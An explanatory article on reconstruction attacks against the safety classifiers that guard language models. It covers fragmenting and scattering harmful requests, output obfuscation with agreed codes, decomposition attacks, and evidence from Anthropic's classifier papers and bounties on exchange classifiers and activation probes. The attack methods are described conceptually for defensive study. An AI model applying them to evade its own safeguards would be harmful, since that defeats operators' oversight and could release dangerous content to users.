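# Reconstruction attacks on the safety classifiers of language models

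## What do safety classifiers check, and what is a reconstruction attack?

A reconstruction attack is a way to get a language model to answer a request that the model's operator wants to block. The attacker breaks the request, or the answer, into pieces that look harmless, scatters them through a longer text, and has the model put them together. The attack works against the filters around the model because none of them processes enough of the harmful content in one place to stop it.

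Suppose a library runs a chatbot that must never reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a filter blocks any message that asks who the murderer is. A reader scatters the words of that question through a long reading list and asks the chatbot to reassemble the question and answer it. The filter classifies the message as a reading list and does not block it, so the chatbot reassembles the question and reveals the murderer.

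Filters of this kind are called safety classifiers. AI companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around that training. A safety classifier is a separate model, or a small addition to the main one, that scores text for harm and can block it. The model it protects is called the guarded model. An input classifier reads only what the user sends. An output classifier reads only what the guarded model writes, usually while the model is still writing.

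When a classifier triggers a block, the system may refuse to answer or cut the answer off partway. It may also pass the request to a less capable model, as the AI company Anthropic does with blocked biology requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026 (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Classifiers are only one layer of protection. Anthropic also lists access controls, the model's own safety training and later monitoring of usage.

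### From a score to a block

A classifier produces a number, such as an estimated probability that a text is harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through.

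Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a small false positive rate blocks many harmless conversations. A service with ten million harmless conversations a day and a false positive rate of 1% would block 100,000 of them, perhaps to catch a handful of dangerous ones. False positives are the main limit on how strict a classifier can be.

Operators sometimes choose to block harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in Anthropic's classifiers. The company sets them to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%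 in the company's tests. A month later, *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions by Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards per coding session, partly because the company had decided to permit the search for software vulnerabilities.

A better classifier can reduce false positives without a matching rise in misses, which moving the threshold alone cannot do. But blocking a particular attack often increases false positives. When researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging work more often. Similarly, an operator could stop reconstruction attacks by blocking every long document with odd fragments in it, but this would also block harmless documents that programmers routinely paste into chatbots.

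### The Constitutional Classifiers of 2025

Anthropic built the system in which researchers later found the weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers built from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what they should permit and block. In the version for chemical weapons, obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals is harmful, while explaining school chemistry or listing common medicines is harmless. Including training data based on the harmless categories improved robustness by over 40%, probably because it taught the classifiers to tell harmless content from harmful content and so let the team set useful thresholds.

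The team then generated training examples with a "helpful-only" language model, one trained to comply with any request. The model wrote questions across all the categories and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. The team made more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and it added harmless text from contractors.

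Two classifiers came out of this. The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole prompt and gives a verdict. The output classifier has a harder job, because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. It therefore gives a new score at every token (a word or part of a word), estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and a label $y$ that equals 1 if the whole answer is harmful, training minimises

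$$\lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

The sum penalises the classifier at each position $T'$ for the gap between its estimate and the true label. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the model from drifting too far from normal language. In use, the first score above the threshold stops the answer permanently. As training went on, the team therefore gradually replaced the score at each position with the highest score up to that position.

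Sharma and colleagues chose token-by-token scoring because it made streaming simple, although they found that a classifier built like the input classifier was more accurate on outputs too. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped 117 answers only after harmful content had appeared.

The output classifier also had a weakness, which the team knew about. It read only the answer, so if a user and the guarded model had agreed on a code earlier in the conversation, a harmful answer in that code could look harmless. The team therefore trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication, or to disguise the answer so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. If an attacker got the instructions for a code past the input classifier, the output classifier would have to check the answer without those instructions.

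The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points in conversations with several turns, and the false positive rate on single questions could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a test for refusals of harmless prompts, refusals could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

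### What the tests of 2025 found

Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which are single attack strategies that get past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain and draw out detailed answers. They chose this focus because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them, so a trick that works on one question in ten is of little use.

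The classifiers did well in automated tests. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the company's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and running the system took 23.7% more compute. Chemistry questions were affected much more, though. The classifiers wrongly flagged about 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

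Human testing came in two rounds, which are easy to confuse because Anthropic later called the second one a bug bounty as well.

The bug bounty tested an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer.

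This result is limited because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a rate too high for a commercial chatbot. The bounty showed that a very strict pair of classifiers can withstand two months of attacks by skilled people. The low refusal figure comes from a later system that the participants never attacked.

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with 339 participants and eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but then four entrants did. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal. The company pointed out that participants could use an automatic grader to check whether they had succeeded, and that it left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have patched them. Both points are fair, but the successful methods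 included using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier, and replacing harmful words with harmless ones. Training the input classifier to block codes had evidently limited attacks that use them without stopping them all.

Participants in the bug bounty had already tried dividing harmful tasks into innocuous-looking parts, although the highest-scoring reports relied mostly on bland paraphrase and on very long answers that earned points through their length. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty prompts, 14% succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier provided most of the added protection, and an attack that could reliably get past it would remove that protection.

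### Three attacks that divide or disguise

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, another Anthropic team (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2025 design further and described two classes of attack that got past it.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces, scatters them through a long, otherwise harmless text, such as computer code, and tells the guarded model to reassemble the request and respond to it. This gets the request past the input classifier. The output classifier still checks the response, so the attacker may also tell the model to disguise its answer.

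That disguise is called output obfuscation, a separate class of attack in which the model writes its answer in a form that looks harmless when read alone. In the library, the reader might agree with the chatbot to call every character by the name of a garden plant. An answer about what the foxglove did in the conservatory then reads like a note on gardening. Cunningham and colleagues add that many disguises, including standard encodings, are readable without the prompt. The troublesome ones make sense only alongside the conversation that set them up. Anthropic attributed part of the weakness to its classifiers judging inputs and outputs separately, when the attackers had linked the two.

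Both differ from a decomposition attack, a term that Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. In a decomposition attack, the attacker uses their own model to split a forbidden question into several innocuous ones, puts these to the guarded model, and combines the useful parts of the replies into an answer. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker uses two models because the guarded model is capable but refuses harmful requests, while the attacker's own model will attempt anything but does not know enough to do the job alone. Our library reader would ask who inherits the house, who left the table at nine and which characters return in the sequel, then work out the murderer at home from the answers.

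Glukhov and colleagues distinguish decomposition attacks from ordinary jailbreaks by what counts as success. An ordinary jailbreak either succeeds or fails, depending on whether the guarded model produces a forbidden text. A decomposition attack succeeds to the degree that it brings the attacker closer to the right answer, even if the guarded model never writes anything forbidden.

| Attack | What the attacker conceals | Who recovers the harmful content | Where |
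|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The request, and sometimes the answer too | The guarded model | Inside the conversation |
| Output obfuscation | The answer | The attacker, who knows the code | Outside, with a key that is in the conversation |
| Decomposition | The purpose behind the questions | The attacker, often with a second model | Outside the guarded model |

These types of attack can overlap. An attacker can combine reconstruction with output obfuscation, and the phrase "breaking a task into innocuous parts", which fits what some bounty participants did, could describe either reconstruction or decomposition, depending on who joined the parts. But the distinction matters for defence. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker has to tell the guarded model how to find the pieces, so the conversation contains both the pieces and the instructions for joining them. With output obfuscation,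 a code agreed in the conversation appears alongside the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore turned to an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. In a decomposition attack, the attacker joins the pieces on their own computer, so a classifier might have only a harmless question and a harmless reply to score, even with the full exchange.

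## Why can a request pass every check and still be understood by the model?

Words that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. A safety classifier that doesn't combine them can therefore give a low score to a harmful request that the guarded model interprets correctly.

### When the whole scores higher than its parts

Let $s$ be the classifier's score for a text, from 0 to 1, and let $\tau$ be the threshold at which the system blocks. An attacker cuts a request into pieces $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the sign $\oplus$ stands for joining pieces in the right order. The attacker looks for a way of cutting such that

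$$\max_i s(p_i) < \tau \le s(p_1 \oplus p_2 \oplus \dots \oplus p_n).$$

Even the most suspicious piece then falls short of the threshold, while the joined request reaches it.

Suppose an office chatbot can search the staff calendar, and Maya's colleagues add a filter to block questions about her surprise party. They set its threshold at 0.50. The scores here are invented.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
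| "Is anyone planning a surprise party for Maya on Friday?" | 0.96 |
| "Is anyone planning" | 0.06 |
| "a surprise" | 0.12 |
| "party for" | 0.17 |
| "Maya on Friday" | 0.05 |
| "Can you book a table for a party of six?" (harmless message) | 0.19 |

Maya puts the four pieces into a long set of meeting minutes and asks the chatbot to join them and answer the resulting request. No piece scores above 0.17.

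Her colleagues could lower the threshold to 0.15, which would catch "party for". It would also block whoever wants the restaurant table. Say the office sends 10,000 harmless messages a day, of which 20 score above 0.50 and 900 score above 0.15. The false positive rate would rise from 0.2% to 9%, and Maya could get under the new threshold by cutting her question again, into single words or letters. Eventually the pieces score just as ordinary fragments of text do, so that for every threshold

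$$\Pr[s(\text{piece}) \ge \tau] = \Pr[s(\text{ordinary fragment}) \ge \tau].$$

A threshold that catches a tenth of the pieces then also flags a tenth of ordinary fragments, and moving it changes both numbers together.

Adding up the scores doesn't help either. Maya's four pieces total 0.40, while a hundred harmless fragments at 0.03 each total 3. The harm depends on how the pieces fit together, which separate scores don't measure.

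Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made the general argument early on, in *LLM Censorship* (2023). A user who knows the structure of a forbidden text can collect its parts as separate, permitted texts and put them into that structure. They argued that this gets around any filter that judges texts one at a time, including one that only matches patterns, unless the operator restricts the model so heavily that it becomes much less useful. Their user joins the parts outside the model, as in a decomposition attack, but the inequality is the same when the guarded model joins them.

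Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a version of this for AI agents. If one agent has ability $u_1$, another has $u_2$, and having both yields a forbidden ability $f$, then the two agents can reach $f$ together even though neither can alone. Spera, who works for the AI company Minerva CQ and reports a provisional patent on the paper's methods, acknowledges that the mathematics is old. The paper's count of real cases is more informative. Of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks in which AI systems used several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed several things at once. Such combinations are evidently common in ordinary work, so an operator can't treat every one as suspicious.

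### Missing view and missing reassembly

A classifier normally receives a whole message with all the pieces in it, so the low scores of separate pieces cannot be the full explanation. Let $x$ be everything in the conversation and $r(x)$ the request that results from following the joining instructions. The guarded model acts on $r(x)$. The classifier scores only $v(x)$, the part of the conversation that it receives, and it misses the attack when

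$$s(v(x)) < \tau \le s(r(x)).$$

This can happen for two reasons that people often confuse. The first is a missing view, where $v(x)$ leaves out some of the pieces or the instructions for joining them, as when an output classifier never receives the prompt. The second is missing reassembly, where the classifier receives everything but does not join the pieces as the guarded model does.

An operator can find out which failure occurred by first giving the classifier the rest of the conversation. If the score now rises above the threshold, the classifier had been given too little of the conversation. If the score stays low, the operator can write out the reassembled request in plain words. A high score then suggests that the classifier failed to reassemble the request. A low score means that the classifier doesn't detect the harm at all, so the attacker didn't need to disguise the request.

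A better classifier cannot fully make up for seeing only part of the conversation. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues prove this for filters that read only the output. They assume that the guarded model can apply any reversible code that a user describes. For any permitted text and any forbidden text, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The user may hold the key to that code, so the filter cannot safely let even the permitted text through, and it must either allow everything or block everything. This is a worst case, and they concede that the models of the time may not have followed such instructions reliably. The proof also assumes that the filter does not know the code, but a classifier that reads the whole conversation usually sees it.

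The 2025 input classifier read the whole prompt, as Sharma and colleagues describe, so it would have received all four of Maya's pieces and her instructions. It failed because it did not put the pieces back together.

Part of the reason is probably that the classifier is weaker than the model it guards. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design, they protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an input classifier made from Claude Haiku 3.5, which belongs to a smaller and cheaper line of models. The two models also have different tasks. The user tells the guarded model to reassemble the request, and it can write out the result before answering, while the classifier only has to produce a verdict.

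Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, checked transcripts from three Claude models that had received science questions in code, and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. This matters because Anthropic built the main external classifier of its 2026 system from Haiku 4.5. The evidence is indirect because the team tested Haiku as a chatbot. A classifier can also flag a message without decoding it, if it has learned that scattered fragments with instructions for joining them are suspicious.

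A filter as strong as the model it guards would be expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) also point out in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an operator could use such a filter in place of the model, and would still have to make the filter itself safe. They therefore assume that the filter uses less computation than the model, and prove that for some models no such filter can work on prompts alone. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle. The guarded model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follows the instruction, but a filter that does much less computation cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

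The theorem rests on a cryptographic assumption and on a specially constructed model, whose behaviour the researchers admit may be "contrived". They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. Their reply is a fair reason not to promise that an input classifier will catch everything. But a reconstruction attack splits a sentence into fragments rather than hiding it in a time-lock puzzle, and a small model can surely learn to join many such fragments. Experiments are needed to show how often it fails in practice.

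Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that when a prompt contains instructions that work like a program, the only general way to learn the outcome is to run the model. The theorem behind this strictly applies to computers with unlimited memory, but virus detection faces the same difficulty in practice. An operator can spend more on a classifier that does more of the reassembly, or let the guarded model do it and check the output, which gives an exchange classifier a chance to catch the attack.

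### Why attackers often disguise the answer too

Splitting the request does nothing about the output classifier, which would still catch a reply that the party starts at six in the kitchen. With $y_{1:t}$ for the answer up to token $t$, the attack has to satisfy both

$$s_{\text{in}}(x) < \tau_{\text{in}} \quad \text{and} \quad \max_t\, s_{\text{out}}(y_{1:t}) < \tau_{\text{out}}.$$

The maximum is there because one high score at any point stops the answer.

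Sometimes a plain answer looks harmless, such as a bare "yes" that would tell Maya what she wants to know. Detailed technical instructions rarely look harmless, so attackers who want them often combine reconstruction with output obfuscation. In Anthropic's published illustration, the pieces of a question are scattered through a codebase, and the model must also disguise its reply.

The combination makes the attack harder to build, because the input classifier also looks for requests to disguise the answer.

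Some disguised answers get past the output classifier even though it could read them without seeing the prompt. When the answer is in a standard encoding, the classifier misses it only because it doesn't decode it. Including the prompt may help the classifier notice that something is wrong, but it would still have to decode the answer to read it.

### What the attack costs the attacker

The guarded model has to find the pieces, join them, work out the answer and perhaps disguise it, which can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss by applying two attacks to the harmless questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Both attacks split the request and disguised the output, but neither used a code that could be read only with the prompt. Claude Opus 4, which reasoned through each problem before choosing an answer, scored 74.2% without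 the attacks, 32.3% under one and 49% under the other.

These are large losses. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the more damaging attack left the model not far above that. A novice who relied on such answers would get a lot of wrong advice.

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless found the results concerning because the two attacks lowered the model's performance by such different amounts. If one disguise lowers it by 42 percentage points and another by 25, attackers can probably find a third that lowers it less. Two attacks on one model cannot show how small the drop could get, or whether a stronger model would lose as much. Both attacks split the request and disguised the answer, so the results also cannot show which of these caused most of the drop.

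Earlier work had already found that the cost varies. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. They defined the "jailbreak tax" as

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}},$$

where BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy and JailUtil is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it doesn't refuse. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear relation to how often an attack got past the refusals. The same calculation puts the loss for Opus 4 at about 56% under one attack and 34% under the other.

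Nikolić and colleagues also compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that more capable models did not pay a lower tax. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in May 2026. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five biology and science tests, and kept the best result from ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker would. Their results on GPQA Diamond were:

| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Average accuracy under 28 attacks | Share lost |
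|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

The two studies used different attacks, which may explain much of their disagreement. In the 2025 study, the attacks that degraded answers the most had another model repeatedly rewrite the prompt, and a stronger guarded model can't recover details lost in the rewriting. Most of the 2026 attacks used ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding.

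The table isn't directly comparable with the two figures for Opus 4, because it averages over many attacks, only a few of which split the request. But the trend is bad for defenders. Attackers care about how good the answers still are, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher under attack than Opus 4.5 did without an attack. Anthropic has since released more capable models, whose answers would lose even less quality under attack if the trend has continued.

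Attacks can still reduce the model's performance. Those that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce it more (a rank correlation of 0.69), which matters for reconstruction attacks because they bury the pieces of a request in other material. Losses were also larger on tasks that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test of nine attacks on longer biology tasks, where a version of Opus 4.6 used tools and delegated work to other agents, the average loss was 40%. That figure is rough because the agents often reverted to plain text that a monitor could have flagged.

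The averages also include many attacks that no longer work, since most of the 28 rarely got past Anthropic's current classifier. The elaborate ciphers that got past it more than half the time reduced the model's performance by about a third. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for strings of text that mislead the classifier. It leaves the question intact, so the guarded model has nothing to reassemble. It was the best of the 28 at getting past the classifier, and it reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by only 2%.

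Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. They still advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of capability in a safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough to release). That advice seems right for reconstruction attacks, because each new model is better at the joining and decoding that Opus 4 struggled with.

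## How does judging the whole exchange help, and how well does it work?

Attacks don't reliably make the model's answers worse, so defenders need classifiers that catch more attacks. One approach is to let the classifier read both the user's messages and the model's replies.

### An early transcript classifier

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, built a classifier like this for a deliberately easy problem, which was only to stop a model from giving detailed, practical help with making a bomb. Their "transcript classifier" was OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to read the user's message and the finished answer, reason through a checklist, and report its verdicts in a fixed format. A program put random tags around the transcript and changed it to capital letters, so that text inside it could not easily pass for instructions to the classifier. The program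 blocked the answer if the classifier ticked any item or departed from the format.

The team compared the transcript classifier with five others by asking what share of harmless requests each would have to refuse to catch every successful jailbreak. They counted a classifier as broken if that share was above 5%. The transcript classifier would have refused only 0.12% of harmless requests under four of the five kinds of attack, while each of the others broke under at least one of those four. The fifth kind was a collection of 321 known jailbreaks, and one of them consistently got through the transcript classifier. The classifier answered only yes or no, so the team had no threshold to lower, and the only way to stop that jailbreak was to refuse everything. None of the other five classifiers broke on this collection.

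This comparison doesn't show that reading both sides made the difference. Two of the other classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 2 with a short prompt and with a long one, also read both sides, and all four attacks broke them. Wang and colleagues tried three of those attacks on a GPT-4o classifier that read only the answer, and it withstood two. It failed against the third, in which text in the answer posed as instructions to the classifier. So a stronger underlying model and better protection against such tricks may explain much of the result. One test also favoured the new classifier, because when the team searched automatically for attacks on each of the others, they kept going until that classifier passed an answer that theirs flagged.

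### Scoring the prompt, then the answer

The transcript classifier waited for the finished answer. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built works while the guarded model is writing. It first scores the prompt $x$ alone, as an input classifier does. If the prompt passes, the guarded model starts to answer, and after each batch of tokens the classifier scores the prompt and the answer so far together. The system blocks if

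$$s(x) \ge \tau \quad \text{or} \quad s(x, y_{1:t}) \ge \tau \ \text{ at any check } t.$$

The classifier stores its computation on the prompt, so it doesn't have to process a long document again at every check.

Suppose Maya hides her question in the meeting minutes again and tells the chatbot to call the party "the audit". An output classifier would see only "The audit starts at six in the kitchen" and let it through. An exchange classifier would also see her instruction. If the chatbot begins by writing out the joined question, the exchange classifier can read it there even if it failed to piece it together from the minutes.

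Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often became detectable to an exchange classifier once the model began to respond. The model often reassembled the fragments in a form that resembled a cipher, and the team had already trained its input classifiers to block ciphers. An exchange classifier can help with both failures described earlier because it receives the part of the conversation that an output classifier lacks, and the guarded model may do some of the reassembly for it. But if the guarded model joins the fragments without writing down the result, the classifier has only the scattered request and the disguised answer.

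The team ran their Haiku 3.5 input classifier on whole exchanges rather than training a special model. This took about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model now processed the answers instead of a smaller one.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, the team put a less compute-intensive classifier in front. It scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false positive in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the operator can set the first threshold low.

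The first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43,$$

and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software, since the new second stage alone was already three times cheaper.

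The drawback is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the better classifier. The team set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from its internal red-teaming (deliberate attacks meant to find weaknesses). Those examples cover the kinds of attack the company already knew about.

### A probe on the guarded model's activations

The first stage used most of the remaining computation, so the team replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The team calculated that a probe on every layer of Google's openly available Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations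 per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Let $\psi_t$ be the activations at token $t$ from all layers, and let $W$ and $b$ be the learned weights. The probe's raw score is $W^\top \psi_t + b$, and training uses its average over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right).$$

The team averaged over a window of $M = 16$ tokens, which stops a single odd word from triggering a flag. In use, a running average replaces the window and needs only one stored number.

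Training is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. For example, two colleagues might paste the same meeting minutes into the chatbot, one asking for a summary and the other asking it to reassemble a hidden question. The same minutes would then appear in both a harmless exchange and a harmful one. A loss that counts every token equally would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the minutes, although they contain nothing harmful yet.

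Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the tokens by the probe's own scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\kappa)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}\exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\kappa)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $\kappa$, which the team set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get. If the probe gives the minutes a score of −4 and the reassembled question +3, each token of the question has $e^7$, or about 1,100, times the weight of a token in the minutes. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on any confident false alarm, which matters because a single false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

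The team tested the probe on about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, which was nearly as good as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged harmless science questions more often, however. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers did. The final system therefore uses the probe on everything, sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and combines their raw scores:

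$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A probe might be especially useful against reconstruction attacks. If the guarded model has worked out the hidden request, its activations may show signs of it, even when a weaker outside classifier couldn't join the pieces. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. Both ideas are plausible, but the published tests don't separate reconstruction attacks from other attacks. The team also limited the saved exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about pieces scattered through longer documents.

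### What the red-teaming found

Anthropic paid people to attack four systems in turn, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants looked for one strategy that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to at least six of the eight questions and an automatic grader scored each of those answers at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

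| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
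| Final system with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and plausible. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The final system's refusal rate was 0.050%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for the team's own version of the older design. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the 2025 paper's figure, which was not statistically significant. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it. Its figure comes from a month in which the classifiers ran on real traffic without blocking anything, while the others come from the first week of actual use.

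The evidence for better security is weaker, because the counts are so small. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, and the red-teamers found two. To see how easily that could happen by chance, suppose that the exchange classifier was no better than the older pair. Each of the 15 vulnerabilities found in the two campaigns would then have had a 226 in 921 chance of turning up in the exchange classifier's campaign, and

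$$\Pr(X \le 2) \approx 0.25, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}\left(15, \tfrac{226}{921}\right).$$

A result at least this good would occur about a quarter of the time without any improvement. The same calculation gives 0.11 for the two-stage system and 0.15 for the final one. Pooling all three systems that read whole exchanges gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000, and a probability of about 0.045. This is better evidence, but pooling treats three different systems as one. All these calculations assume that queries are independent, but one person may send thousands of them to develop a single attack.

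The campaigns differed in other ways too. Cunningham and colleagues argue that changing the guarded model matters little, because the 2025 results showed that classifiers provide most of the protection. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the later systems may be better than their counts suggest. But attacks that answered fewer questions earned less under the new rules, which may have discouraged people from submitting them.

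Even a clear difference between the first two systems would not prove that context was the reason. The exchange classifier read the answers with a larger model than the older output classifier did, and the larger model alone could have caught more attacks. Researchers could test the effect of context by running the same Haiku-sized model on answers with and without their prompts. They would also need to report reconstruction attacks separately, since the published totals include every kind of attack.

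The time attackers needed doesn't settle how well judging the whole exchange works. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours' work. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

No attack in the bounty got answers to all eight questions from either of the last two systems, and Anthropic describes the final one as having no known universal jailbreak. Anthropic is using the term more strictly here than in the 2025 definition, repeated by Cunningham and colleagues, which requires success on only a majority of questions. Under that definition, an attack that got answers to six of the eight would seem to count as a universal jailbreak.

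The result also depends on who is attacking. In a footnote, the team reports that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries. The final system received about a third as many queries, so the failure to find a universal jailbreak for it is weak evidence that none exists.

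### What companies use now

Anthropic has kept the two-stage design and extended it to cybersecurity. Its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic and a separate language model that decides, together with the probe, whether to block. Anthropic trained these classifiers mainly on long tasks in which the model uses tools. In tests without evasion attempts, they flagged 407 of 410 hacking sessions. Flagging took 27 turns on average, so a classifier for such work has to keep scoring long after a harmless opening.

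The refusal rate of 0.05% doesn't apply to these newer classifiers, which covered far more subjects. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests.

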